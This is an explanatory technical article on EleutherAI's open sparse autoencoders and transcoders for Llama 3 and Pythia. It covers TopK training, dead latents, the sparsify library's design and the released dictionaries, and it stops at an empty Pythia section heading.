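# EleutherAI's open sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Llama 3 and Pythia

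## Sparse dictionaries, and what outside researchers had in mid-2024

Since mid-2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute, has published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for two families of language models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3 and EleutherAI's own Pythia. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each of the larger network's internal vectors as a sum of a few components, each of which researchers hope a person can interpret. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts.

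### The residual stream, the MLP and the neuron

A transformer, the usual type of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes at each token a probability for every possible next one. On the way from input to output, each token position carries a vector of *d* numbers. In the smallest Pythia model *d* is 512; in Llama 3 8B, the version with eight billion parameters, it is 4,096. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the whole computation as a series of additions to this running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feedforward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), processes each position on its own. Without the normalisation steps and bias terms, a layer computes

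$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x, \text{earlier positions})$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x_{\text{mid}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the vector into a longer list of numbers, the nonlinear function $g$ acts on each number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to width *d*. A neuron is one of $g$'s outputs. An activation is any value or vector that the model computes on a given text.

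Most neurons are hard to interpret, although they look like the natural parts to study because $g$ treats each one separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

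The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored additional features in non-perpendicular directions. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise. The experiments used small networks and synthetic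 data, and Elhage and colleagues left open how much of the result carries over to real models.

Superposition probably doesn't fully explain mixed neurons either. The Anthropic group first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but Bricken and colleagues report that the neurons stayed mixed. They explain this with an example in which four equally common features each predict a different next token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so ordinary training will tend to produce it. For this reason, the group stopped trying to design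 readable models and turned to decomposing trained ones.

### Splitting an activation into latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the decomposing. It has *n* hidden units, the latents, and *n* is usually much larger than *d*; the ratio *n*/*d* is the expansion factor. Each latent owns two vectors. Its encoder vector determines how strongly the latent responds to an activation, and its decoder vector is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Researchers call the whole set of latents a dictionary. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, the encoder and decoder are

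$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset, $z$ holds the *n* latent values, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small.

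In a toy example with 4 dimensions, 8 latents and *k* = 2, let the offset be zero, let each latent's encoder vector equal its decoder vector, and let the activation be $x = (3, 4, -1, 6)$.

| Latent | Direction | Score before TopK | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
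| 6 | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 4.2 | 0 |
| 8 | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | −4.4 | 0 |

Latents 4 and 5 remain, and the decoder adds 6 × (0, 0, 0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) to get (3, 4, 0, 6). The reconstruction misses the −1 in the third place, which gives a squared error of 1. If latent 5 were active on French text and latent 4 inside quotation marks, an analyst could read this activation as "French, in a quotation". Training doesn't use these labels, which analysts assign afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each latent.

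Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They judged the typical latent interpretable but took no position on whether a model is fundamentally composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), independent work from about the same time, reports a similar result. Its dictionary features were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods, and finding them took far less computing power than training the models under study.

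### The L1 penalty and TopK

Both of these early efforts predate the use of TopK on language models. The standard recipe in 2023 put a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, where TopK stands above, and it got sparsity from an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The L1 norm $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute latent values, so every active latent adds to the loss and training pushes most of them to zero. Because $\lambda$ controls the number of active latents only indirectly, researchers have to find a good setting by trial and error.

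The penalty also causes shrinkage, in which the autoencoder activates the right latents but systematically understates their values. This happens because the penalty grows with the size of a latent's value, rather than depending only on whether the latent is active. In the toy case, with latents 4 and 5 active and $\lambda = 1$, the values that minimize the loss are 5.5 and 4.5 instead of 6 and 5. The squared error rises from 1 to 1.5, but the penalty falls from 11 to 10, so the total loss drops from 12 to 11.5.

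TopK removes the penalty and sets the number of active latents directly, to *k*. Makhzani and Frey proposed the idea in 2013, and OpenAI scaled it up. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They also tested for shrinkage by freezing a trained decoder and its choice of active latents, then searching for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. These values tended to be larger than the originals for ReLU dictionaries, as the shrinkage account predicts, but not for TopK dictionaries. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two, so shrinkage cannot be the only reason TopK does better. On GPT-2 small, an open OpenAI model from 2019, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at equal sparsity and about as well as Gated autoencoders, which separate the choice of latents from the estimate of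 their values.

TopK has drawbacks. Every token gets exactly *k* latents regardless of its importance, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". A TopK dictionary also overfits to its *k*, so reconstruction deteriorates if a user later allows many more active latents than in training. A variant called Multi-TopK eased this problem. Large dictionaries of any kind also develop dead latents, which permanently stop activating during training. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. OpenAI reduced the share to 7% in its largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that puts dead latents to use.

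### Transcoders and measures of fit

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. An MLP transcoder takes $x_{\text{mid}}$ and predicts the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so it gives a sparse approximation of the MLP's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and found that they performed at least as well as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. EleutherAI's later skip transcoders build on this design.

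Two numbers describe how well a dictionary fits. Variance explained compares its squared error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$, over many tokens:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. If the mean activation in the toy case were zero, that vector would contribute an error of 1 against a baseline of 62, so about 98% would be explained.

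A high value can still mislead, because the missing part may be small but important for what the model does next. To test for this, researchers run the model once normally and once with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and measure the increase in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, is the average over tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of that probability has dropped by about a tenth.

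Some papers convert this into a percentage of "loss recovered", using a model with the activation set to zero as the baseline. At least in the residual stream, that baseline is so bad that almost any dictionary looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

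Neither measure shows whether the latents mean anything. An infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning each one its own latent, without having any interpretable structure. In OpenAI's dictionaries, a large share of randomly chosen activations did not yet fit a single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4.

### EleutherAI and its two target models

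EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to build an open replication of OpenAI's GPT-3. (Gao later moved to OpenAI and became the first author of the TopK paper.) EleutherAI describes its early work as providing access. It released the Pile, a large public training corpus, at the end of 2020, then a series of open models up to GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Most contributors had forty-hour jobs elsewhere that left too little time for research, and in early 2023 the group became a non-profit institute. When it announced the change, over twenty regular contributors were working full-time. One of its stated aims is to keep the study of large models from being limited to a handful of companies. Nora Belrose leads its interpretability team, which also includes David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo.

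*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each training run used about 300 billion tokens. Within each version of the suite, all sizes were trained on the data in the same order, and a public tool reproduces the exact batch at any training step. Each model has 154 checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights: one before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. Researchers can therefore train dictionaries on the same layer at several checkpoints to study when a feature appeared and what data the model had just been trained on.

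Pythia's architecture differs from the equations above in a way that matters for transcoders. Its attention block and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP reads the residual stream from before the layer's attention output is added, rather than $x_{\text{mid}}$.

Pythia's models, especially the small ones, cannot do much. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* gives a score of 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where random guessing yields 25%. This is a weakness in a suite meant for research on language models, because a latent for legal reasoning, for example, is unlikely to turn up in a model that cannot reason about law.

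Llama 3 8B filled that gap. Meta released it in April 2024, and it was among the strongest downloadable models of its size. It has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the same as Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, but Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a single high-end graphics card. It is less transparent than Pythia because Meta did not publish the training data.

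### Public dictionaries by June 2024

In the first half of 2024, outside researchers who wanted ready-made dictionaries mostly had to study GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. *GPT2-Small*, a page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists the releases by month. Joseph Bloom released the first dictionaries in February, for the residual stream at every layer. Each had about 25,000 latents for 768 dimensions, an expansion factor of 32, and Bloom trained them with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens, according to the model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*. A set for the outputs of the attention blocks followed in March. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports that these dictionaries often recovered more than 80% of the loss relative to zeroing the activation, though the caution above about that baseline applies here too. Apollo Research, a safety organisation,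 released dictionaries in May that it had trained on the model's output predictions instead of on reconstruction error, and OpenAI released its TopK set in June.

The list covers a single model, but the situation for other models was similar. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues surveyed earlier public dictionaries and named those by Sam Marks and Bloom, all for small open models. Companies owned the large dictionaries, which were for closed models. Anthropic had trained one with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. OpenAI published a website for browsing the latents of its GPT-4 dictionary, but without GPT-4's weights, outsiders could not run the dictionary on new text, switch off a latent to see the effect, or check the reported fit.

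Neither list included a set of dictionaries for every layer of an open model with billions of parameters. The method was available, because OpenAI had published its code with the paper, but engineering and the cost of computing remained obstacles. A model like Llama 3 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each of 32 layers, and a dictionary must be trained on billions of tokens.

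## The training library, from May 2024 (sae, later sparsify)

EleutherAI's *sparsify* is a library for training TopK dictionaries on many layers of a language model at once. EleutherAI created its public repository, originally named sae, on 24 May 2024, shortly before OpenAI published its TopK paper. The library works with Hugging Face models and has an MIT licence. In the README, EleutherAI describes its method as "roughly following" OpenAI's recipe.

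### One training step

For a sparse autoencoder, a training step goes as follows:

1. The library runs the language model on a batch of text, usually in sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. At each chosen hookpoint, meaning a named place in the model such as `layers.10`, it reads the activation $x$ for every token. The default hookpoints are the residual stream at each layer.
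3. The encoder scores all *n* latents, and TopK keeps the *k* largest scores.
4. The decoder builds $\hat{x}$ from those *k* latents. The others contribute nothing, so the decoder can skip them.
5. The library computes the squared error, works out how each weight of the dictionary affected it, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It then discards the activations and moves on to new text.

For a transcoder, the library reads a component's input in step 2 and compares the decoder's result with the component's output in step 5.

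*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives typical settings for a run of this kind. It trained one dictionary on the MLP output of each of 16 layers, each with 131,072 latents and *k* = 32. Each update used 16,384 tokens, in eight sequences of 2,048.

In OpenAI's recipe, each decoder vector starts in a random direction and the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, so each latent at first responds most strongly to activations that point in the direction it writes. Copying makes less sense for a transcoder, because its encoder and decoder work with different vectors. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) instead start the decoder at zero, so an untrained transcoder returns the same vector for every input.

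The recipe also rescales every decoder vector to length one after each update. Otherwise, training could double a latent's encoder vector and halve its decoder vector. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction would stay the same, but its score would double, and it would displace other latents from the top *k*. With decoder vectors of length one, a latent's value is the length of the vector it contributes, so TopK selects the latents with the largest contributions. In a guide to training SAEs, the researcher Sam Stevens describes a companion step that removes the part of each gradient that points along the decoder vector. That part would only change the vector's length, and the rescaling would undo the change.

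### Dead latents and Multi-TopK

Only the latents that TopK keeps receive a gradient. A latent that never reaches the top *k* therefore gets no signal to improve, and it stays dead. The auxiliary loss, or AuxK, gives dead latents a separate task, which is to reconstruct whatever the live latents missed. Gao and colleagues define it as

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

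Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ holds the values of the $k_{\text{aux}}$ highest-scoring dead latents, where $k_{\text{aux}}$ is typically 512. The total loss is $\mathcal{L} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. OpenAI counted a latent as dead once it had not activated for 10 million tokens. With 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, the average latent activates about 2,400 times in that many tokens, so a latent must activate far less often than average to count as dead.

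In the toy case from the previous section, the two active latents did not reconstruct the −1 in the third place, so $e = (0, 0, -1, 0)$. Suppose there is also a dead latent with decoder vector (0, 0, −1, 0) that responds to this activation with a value of 0.5. This is too low to be selected over the latents with values 6 and 5, so the ordinary loss gives it no gradient. Under the auxiliary loss it produces $\hat{e} = (0, 0, -0.5, 0)$, for a squared error of 0.25, and training raises its response towards 1. If it later responds more strongly to other activations, it can reach the top *k* and contribute to the main reconstruction.

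The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses scores the encoder has already calculated. At large scale it very occasionally produced invalid numbers, and OpenAI set it to zero for that step to keep the run from collapsing.

EleutherAI implemented AuxK early but did not always use it. AlignmentResearch's *K-Sparse Autoencoders for Mamba*, the safety organisation FAR AI's copy of the early library, preserves one of the first READMEs. The README's example command for Llama 3 8B switches the loss off by setting $\alpha$ to zero, without giving a reason. Paulo and colleagues also trained their sparse coders on squared error alone. Other groups have kept using the idea. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) has an auxiliary penalty with the same 1/32 weight, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the loss to transcoders that share one budget of active latents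 across layers.

OpenAI's other addition, Multi-TopK, addresses the tendency of a TopK dictionary to overfit to its *k*. The dictionary reconstructs each activation twice from the same scores, with different numbers of latents, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors. OpenAI's example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with *k* active latents. The toy dictionary shows why the second term matters. With *k* = 2, its error is 1. With all eight latents active, the contributions add up to (6, 8, −2, 12), exactly twice the activation, and the error jumps to 62. Ordinary TopK training never sees this failure. Multi-TopK counts it, for a total of 1 + 62/8 = 8.75, and so pushes the dictionary towards latents that still work together when more of them are active. In exchange, reconstruction at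 the original *k* gets slightly worse.

### The learning rate

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights, and larger dictionaries need smaller steps. In EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the README of the packaged library, the default rate falls with the inverse square root of the number of latents. EleutherAI doesn't state the constant there, but two studies from 2025 write out a rule of the same form for their own TopK dictionaries:

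$$\eta = \frac{2 \times 10^{-4}}{\sqrt{n / 16{,}384}}$$

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) applies this learning-rate scaling rule to models of antibody sequences. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) credits the rule to TinySAE, a separate implementation. If sparsify uses the same constant, a dictionary for the smallest Pythia model with an expansion factor of 32 would have 512 × 32 = 16,384 latents and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. For Llama 3 8B, the same expansion factor gives 131,072 latents, eight times as many, so the learning rate would be lower by a factor of √8, at about 7.1 × 10⁻⁵.

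This rule lets a user train on components of different widths without tuning each one. In GPT-2 small, the attention output has 768 dimensions and the MLP has 3,072 neurons. With an expansion factor of 32, the library gives the MLP neurons four times as many latents as the attention output and half the learning rate.

### Computing activations on the fly

The library's most important design choice is never to store activations. Earlier projects usually stored them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes running the model once, saving one layer's activations, and then training on the saved file for one to three passes. That study used 5 to 50 million activation vectors. Even at Llama 3 8B's width, 50 million vectors would take up only about 410 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

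EleutherAI's Llama 3 8B dictionaries needed far more data. For 8.5 billion tokens, one layer's activations would require

$$8.5 \times 10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 70 \text{ terabytes}$$

Activations from all 32 layers would take up about 2.2 petabytes. Few academic groups could store that much, let alone read it fast enough to keep their graphics cards (GPUs) busy. The library computes activations during training instead of storing them, so disk space doesn't limit the amount of training text.

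Because the library doesn't save activations, every new run has to put all the text through the language model again. EleutherAI acknowledges that this makes it slower to try different hyperparameters, the settings such as *k* that a researcher chooses before training. How much slower depends on how many dictionaries share a run. A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion for Llama 3 8B. The encoder of one dictionary with 131,072 latents needs 2 × 4,096 × 131,072, or about 1.1 billion, and the rest of the dictionary's training step takes less compute than the encoder, according to Gao and colleagues. If a researcher trains a single dictionary, running the language model is therefore over 90% of the work, and saved activations would make a second run much faster. With a dictionary at each of the 32 layers, the encoders need about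 34 billion operations per token, and the language model's share falls to about a third.

On-the-fly computation thus suits a group that wants dictionaries for a whole model and already knows which settings to use. The early library fitted this purpose closely because it could only train on every layer's residual stream at once. EleutherAI soon added options to skip layers and to choose other hookpoints by name pattern. For example, `h.*.attn` selects every attention block in GPT-2.

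### Many layers on several GPUs

Memory is the main difficulty in training many dictionaries together. A dictionary with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B has about 1.07 billion parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. During training, a GPU has to hold each parameter, its gradient and, with the Adam optimizer, two running averages. At four bytes per number, this comes to about 17 gigabytes per dictionary.

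By default, the library copies every dictionary to every GPU. Each GPU processes different text, and the GPUs then combine their gradients. EleutherAI calls this method simple but "very memory inefficient". Sixteen dictionaries, one for each even-numbered layer of Llama 3 8B, would need about 275 gigabytes of memory on each GPU, far more than any single GPU had in 2024.

The `--distribute_modules` option places different dictionaries on different GPUs instead. (It was originally named `--distribute_layers`, when the library handled only whole layers.) With eight GPUs and sixteen dictionaries, each GPU holds two, which take up about 34 gigabytes by the same estimate. The number of GPUs must divide the number of layers evenly, so eight GPUs can share 16 or 32 layers but not the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

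EleutherAI's example command for the even layers of Llama 3 8B saves memory in two further ways. It loads the language model in 8-bit precision, which reduces the model's weights from about 16 gigabytes to 8. Because this rounds the weights slightly, the dictionaries learn from activations that may differ a little from those of the full-precision model that a user later studies. The command also splits each minibatch into two microbatches before encoding. This saves memory because the encoder computes a score for every latent before TopK discards most of them. At four bytes per score, 2,048 tokens produce about one gigabyte of scores per dictionary.

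With these measures, EleutherAI says training needs no more than 48 gigabytes per GPU on a machine with eight GPUs. By the rough estimate here, two dictionaries and the 8-bit model take up about 42 gigabytes, which leaves 6 for activations and scores, though the actual breakdown depends on the optimizer and the number format. Cards with 48 gigabytes were common in university clusters in 2024, so training dictionaries for half the layers of Llama 3 8B did not require the largest data-centre hardware.

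### A new name and later options

The name sae became too narrow once the library also trained transcoders. The repository was still called sae on 27 January 2025. By 16 April, when EleutherAI first published the library as an installable package, it was called sparsify, or eai-sparsify on the Python package index.

The first package's README already covers several additions. Users can fine-tune a published dictionary on new text instead of training one from nothing. EleutherAI lists three other options as experimental:

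- **k decay** starts training with more active latents and lowers the number linearly to the target. More latents receive gradients early on, which gives them a better chance of finding a use before competition tightens.
- **GroupMax** replaces TopK. EleutherAI doesn't explain it in the README, but going by its name, it keeps the largest value in each of several groups of latents rather than the largest values overall.
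- **End-to-end training** replaces squared error with a loss on the language model's predictions. One version minimizes cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place. The other minimizes the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i / q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the original model's probability for token *i* and $q_i$ is the probability with the reconstruction in place.

End-to-end training sends gradients back through the later layers of the language model, which takes more time and memory. Apollo Research had already used this method for its GPT-2 small dictionaries. Later READMEs document a `--transcode` option, which trains transcoders instead of autoencoders.

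Some experiments remained in separate branches of the code. In an undated blog post, EleutherAI describes an attempt to reduce the computation needed for the encoder, which accounts for most of the total. The method, product key memory, replaces one large encoder with two small ones. Each latent corresponds to a pair of units, one from each small encoder, and its score is the sum of their scores, with negative sums set to zero. Two encoders with 400 units each can therefore address 160,000 latents. However, latents that share a unit can no longer respond independently of one another.

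Stepan Shabalin and Gonçalo Paulo tested this on three layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, using transcoders with expansion factors of 32 to 512. They trained on 0.3 billion tokens, about a twentieth of their usual amount. The new design could have up to four times as many latents as the ordinary one and still train faster, and its latents scored slightly higher on automated interpretability tests. But it needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and the largest versions were slower and less accurate than ordinary transcoders. The speed advantage also varied between layers, and the team was unsure whether the method was worth using. The same runs used k decay. They started with four times as many active latents as the input had dimensions and lowered the number over the first four-fifths of training.

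### Limits and upkeep

As of version 1.3.0, EleutherAI still names three limits. A user who sets the number of latents or the learning rate by hand must use the same value at every hookpoint. The library can't cache activations, although caching has been on the to-do list since the first months. It also has no L1 penalty, and EleutherAI does not plan to add one because it considers TopK a Pareto improvement, meaning better on sparsity or reconstruction and worse on neither. OpenAI's comparison on GPT-2 small supports this judgement about L1, though TopK showed no clear lead over Gated autoencoders. The to-do list still includes an evaluation of how much the model's predictions change when a reconstruction replaces the real activation. A user who trains with squared error has to measure that separately.

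SAELens, the alternative that EleutherAI names, has nearly the opposite design. It can cache activations on disk, so a researcher can try many settings on one layer without rerunning the language model each time. Its documentation, Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, lists the L1 recipe, Gated autoencoders and TopK. It also lists JumpReLU, which keeps every value above a learned threshold, and BatchTopK, which applies one limit to a whole batch so that some tokens can use more latents than others. An older version of the documentation, SAELens' *Training SAEs*, describes configuring each run with a single hookpoint, whereas sparsify handles a whole model in one run. SAELens is therefore better for comparing methods on one layer, and sparsify is better for producing a complete set of TopK dictionaries for a large model.

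According to piwheels' *eai-sparsify* (2025), EleutherAI published six versions of sparsify on 16 and 17 April 2025, three in September, and version 1.3.0 on 17 November 2025. No later release is on record, and it is unclear whether EleutherAI still actively maintains the library in late 2026. SourcePulse's *sparsify by EleutherAI*, an undated listing, gives the repository's age as one year, which places the listing between mid-2025 and mid-2026. It shows a code change two days before the listing, but only one new issue and no pull requests in the preceding month.

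## The Llama 3 and Pythia dictionaries, released from summer 2024

In the summer and early autumn of 2024, EleutherAI released nine sets of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Pythia models. Each set is a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, with a separate folder for each hookpoint. Each folder contains the weights of one dictionary and its configuration file, `cfg.json`. Most repositories also have a model card that briefly describes their contents.

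The table uses the library's layer numbers, which start at zero, so layer 24 is the 25th layer. A dash marks a detail missing from the published descriptions, though a user can still find *k* in `cfg.json`. The Pythia dates show when each repository was last changed.

| Repository | Model | Hookpoints | Latents | *k* | Training data | Tokens | Uploaded | State of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
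| `sae-llama-3-8b-32x` | Llama 3 8B | Residual stream, at all layers according to EleutherAI | 131,072 | — | RedPajama 1T sample | — | By 9 July 2024 | — |
| `sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2` | Llama 3 8B | Token embeddings; residual stream at odd layers 1–29 and layer 24 | 131,072 | — | RedPajama v2 | 8.5 billion planned | 12 and 16 July 2024 | Layer 24 complete, the rest at step 7,000 |
| `sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x` | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP outputs at layers 23 and 29 | 131,072 | 128 | RedPajama v2 | 8.5 billion | July or August 2024 | Complete, by its card |
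| `sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x` | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream and MLP outputs at layers 23 and 29 | 262,144 | — | RedPajama v2 | 8.5 billion | About September 2024 | Complete, by its card |
| `sae-pythia-70m-32k` | Pythia-70M | MLP outputs at all 6 layers; residual stream at layers 1–5 or more | 32,768 | 16 | The Pile | 8.2 billion | 5 August 2024 | Complete, by its card |
| `sae-pythia-160m-32k` | Pythia-160M | MLP outputs and residual stream at all 12 layers | 32,768 | 32 | The Pile | 8.2 billion | 5 August 2024 | Complete, by its card |
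| `sae-pythia-410m-65k` | Pythia-410M | Includes the MLP output at layer 14 | 65,536 | — | — | — | 5 August 2024 | — |
| `sae-pythia-70m-deduped-32k` | Pythia-70M, deduplicated | Includes the residual stream at layers 2–4 | 32,768 | 16 | — | — | 15 August 2024 | — |
| `sae-pythia-160m-deduped-32k` | Pythia-160M, deduplicated | — | 32,768 | — | — | — | 15 August 2024 | — |

### Llama 3 8B

The first Llama 3 set was online by 9 July 2024. EleutherAI renamed the folders three times that day, and one of the changes, recorded in the history of its *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024), fixed an off-by-one error. Anyone with an older copy may want to check which layer each file belongs to. Every layer's activations have the same width, so a dictionary applied one layer too early or too late runs without an error message but reconstructs the activations less accurately.

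In its two-sentence model card for this set, EleutherAI names the model, the residual stream and the corpus (RedPajama), but not the number of tokens or *k*. A tag on the repository identifies the corpus as a sample of the original RedPajama, an open training corpus of about a trillion tokens from the company Together.

EleutherAI uploaded a second version, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, on 12 July. The training data was a sample of RedPajama v2, Together's later corpus, and the sample contained about 8.5 billion tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer. According to the model card, only the dictionary for layer 24 had finished training on the full sample. The others were early checkpoints of a run still in progress, last uploaded at step 7,000, and EleutherAI planned to update them as the run went on.

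Those updates don't seem to have come. EleutherAI uploaded the finished layer 24 to *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) on 16 July. In about May 2025, the repository's history had six commits, none made after that day.

It's hard to say how undertrained the other 16 dictionaries are, because the card doesn't give the number of tokens per step. With 16,384 tokens per step, as in the multilingual study described earlier, 7,000 steps would cover about 115 million tokens, or just over 1% of the planned total. With batches 64 times as large, they would cover 7.3 billion, or 86%. Researchers comparing layers within version 2 should leave out layer 24 or treat it separately, because any difference between it and its neighbours may come from the amount of training.

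One of the unfinished dictionaries is for the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each with a fixed embedding, so this dictionary has more latents than distinct vectors to reconstruct. In principle, every token could have its own latent, in which case the reconstruction would be perfect but an analyst would learn nothing new from it.

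Of EleutherAI's Llama dictionaries, only the first set seems to cover all layers, though people sometimes describe the dictionaries in general that way. The library's README uses the first set as its example of loading the dictionaries for "all layers" at once, and the earliest version of the library could only train on every layer together. EleutherAI's file listing shows that version 2 covers 16 of the 32 layers, namely the odd layers from 1 to 29 and layer 24. A user who needs adjacent layers, for example to follow a feature from one layer to the next, therefore has only layers 23, 24 and 25 in version 2, and one of those three had a different amount of training.

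### Llama 3.1 8B

Meta released Llama 3.1 in late July 2024, which may be why EleutherAI left version 2 as it was. The two sets for Llama 3.1 8B cover only layers 23 and 29, but they add a second kind of hookpoint, the MLP output.

The smaller set, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, contains two dictionaries, one for each layer's MLP output. The configuration file for layer 29 sets *k* = 128, so about one latent in a thousand is active at each token. The larger set, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, doubles the number of latents and adds the residual stream at both layers. EleutherAI trained it with the Multi-TopK loss, so users can change the number of active latents when running a dictionary.

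EleutherAI tested its automated explanation pipeline on the larger set, among others. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 60 latents were active per token in all the dictionaries they used. For this set, that would be less than half the *k* of the 32x dictionaries.

Outsiders can also browse the larger set without downloading it, because Neuronpedia hosts it along with machine-written explanations. In 2025, though, visitors to Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* could not run the dictionaries on new text. The release was probably later than July 2024, the date given in Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B*. The files were about eight months old in May 2025, which suggests September. Neuronpedia also gives July for another group's Llama 3.1 dictionaries, so July may be when the language model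 was released.

The Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries are not interchangeable. Both models have 4,096-dimensional activations, so a dictionary for one accepts activations from the other, but its latents were fitted to a model with different weights. Anyone who uses a dictionary with the other model should at least measure the reconstruction error first.

### Pythia

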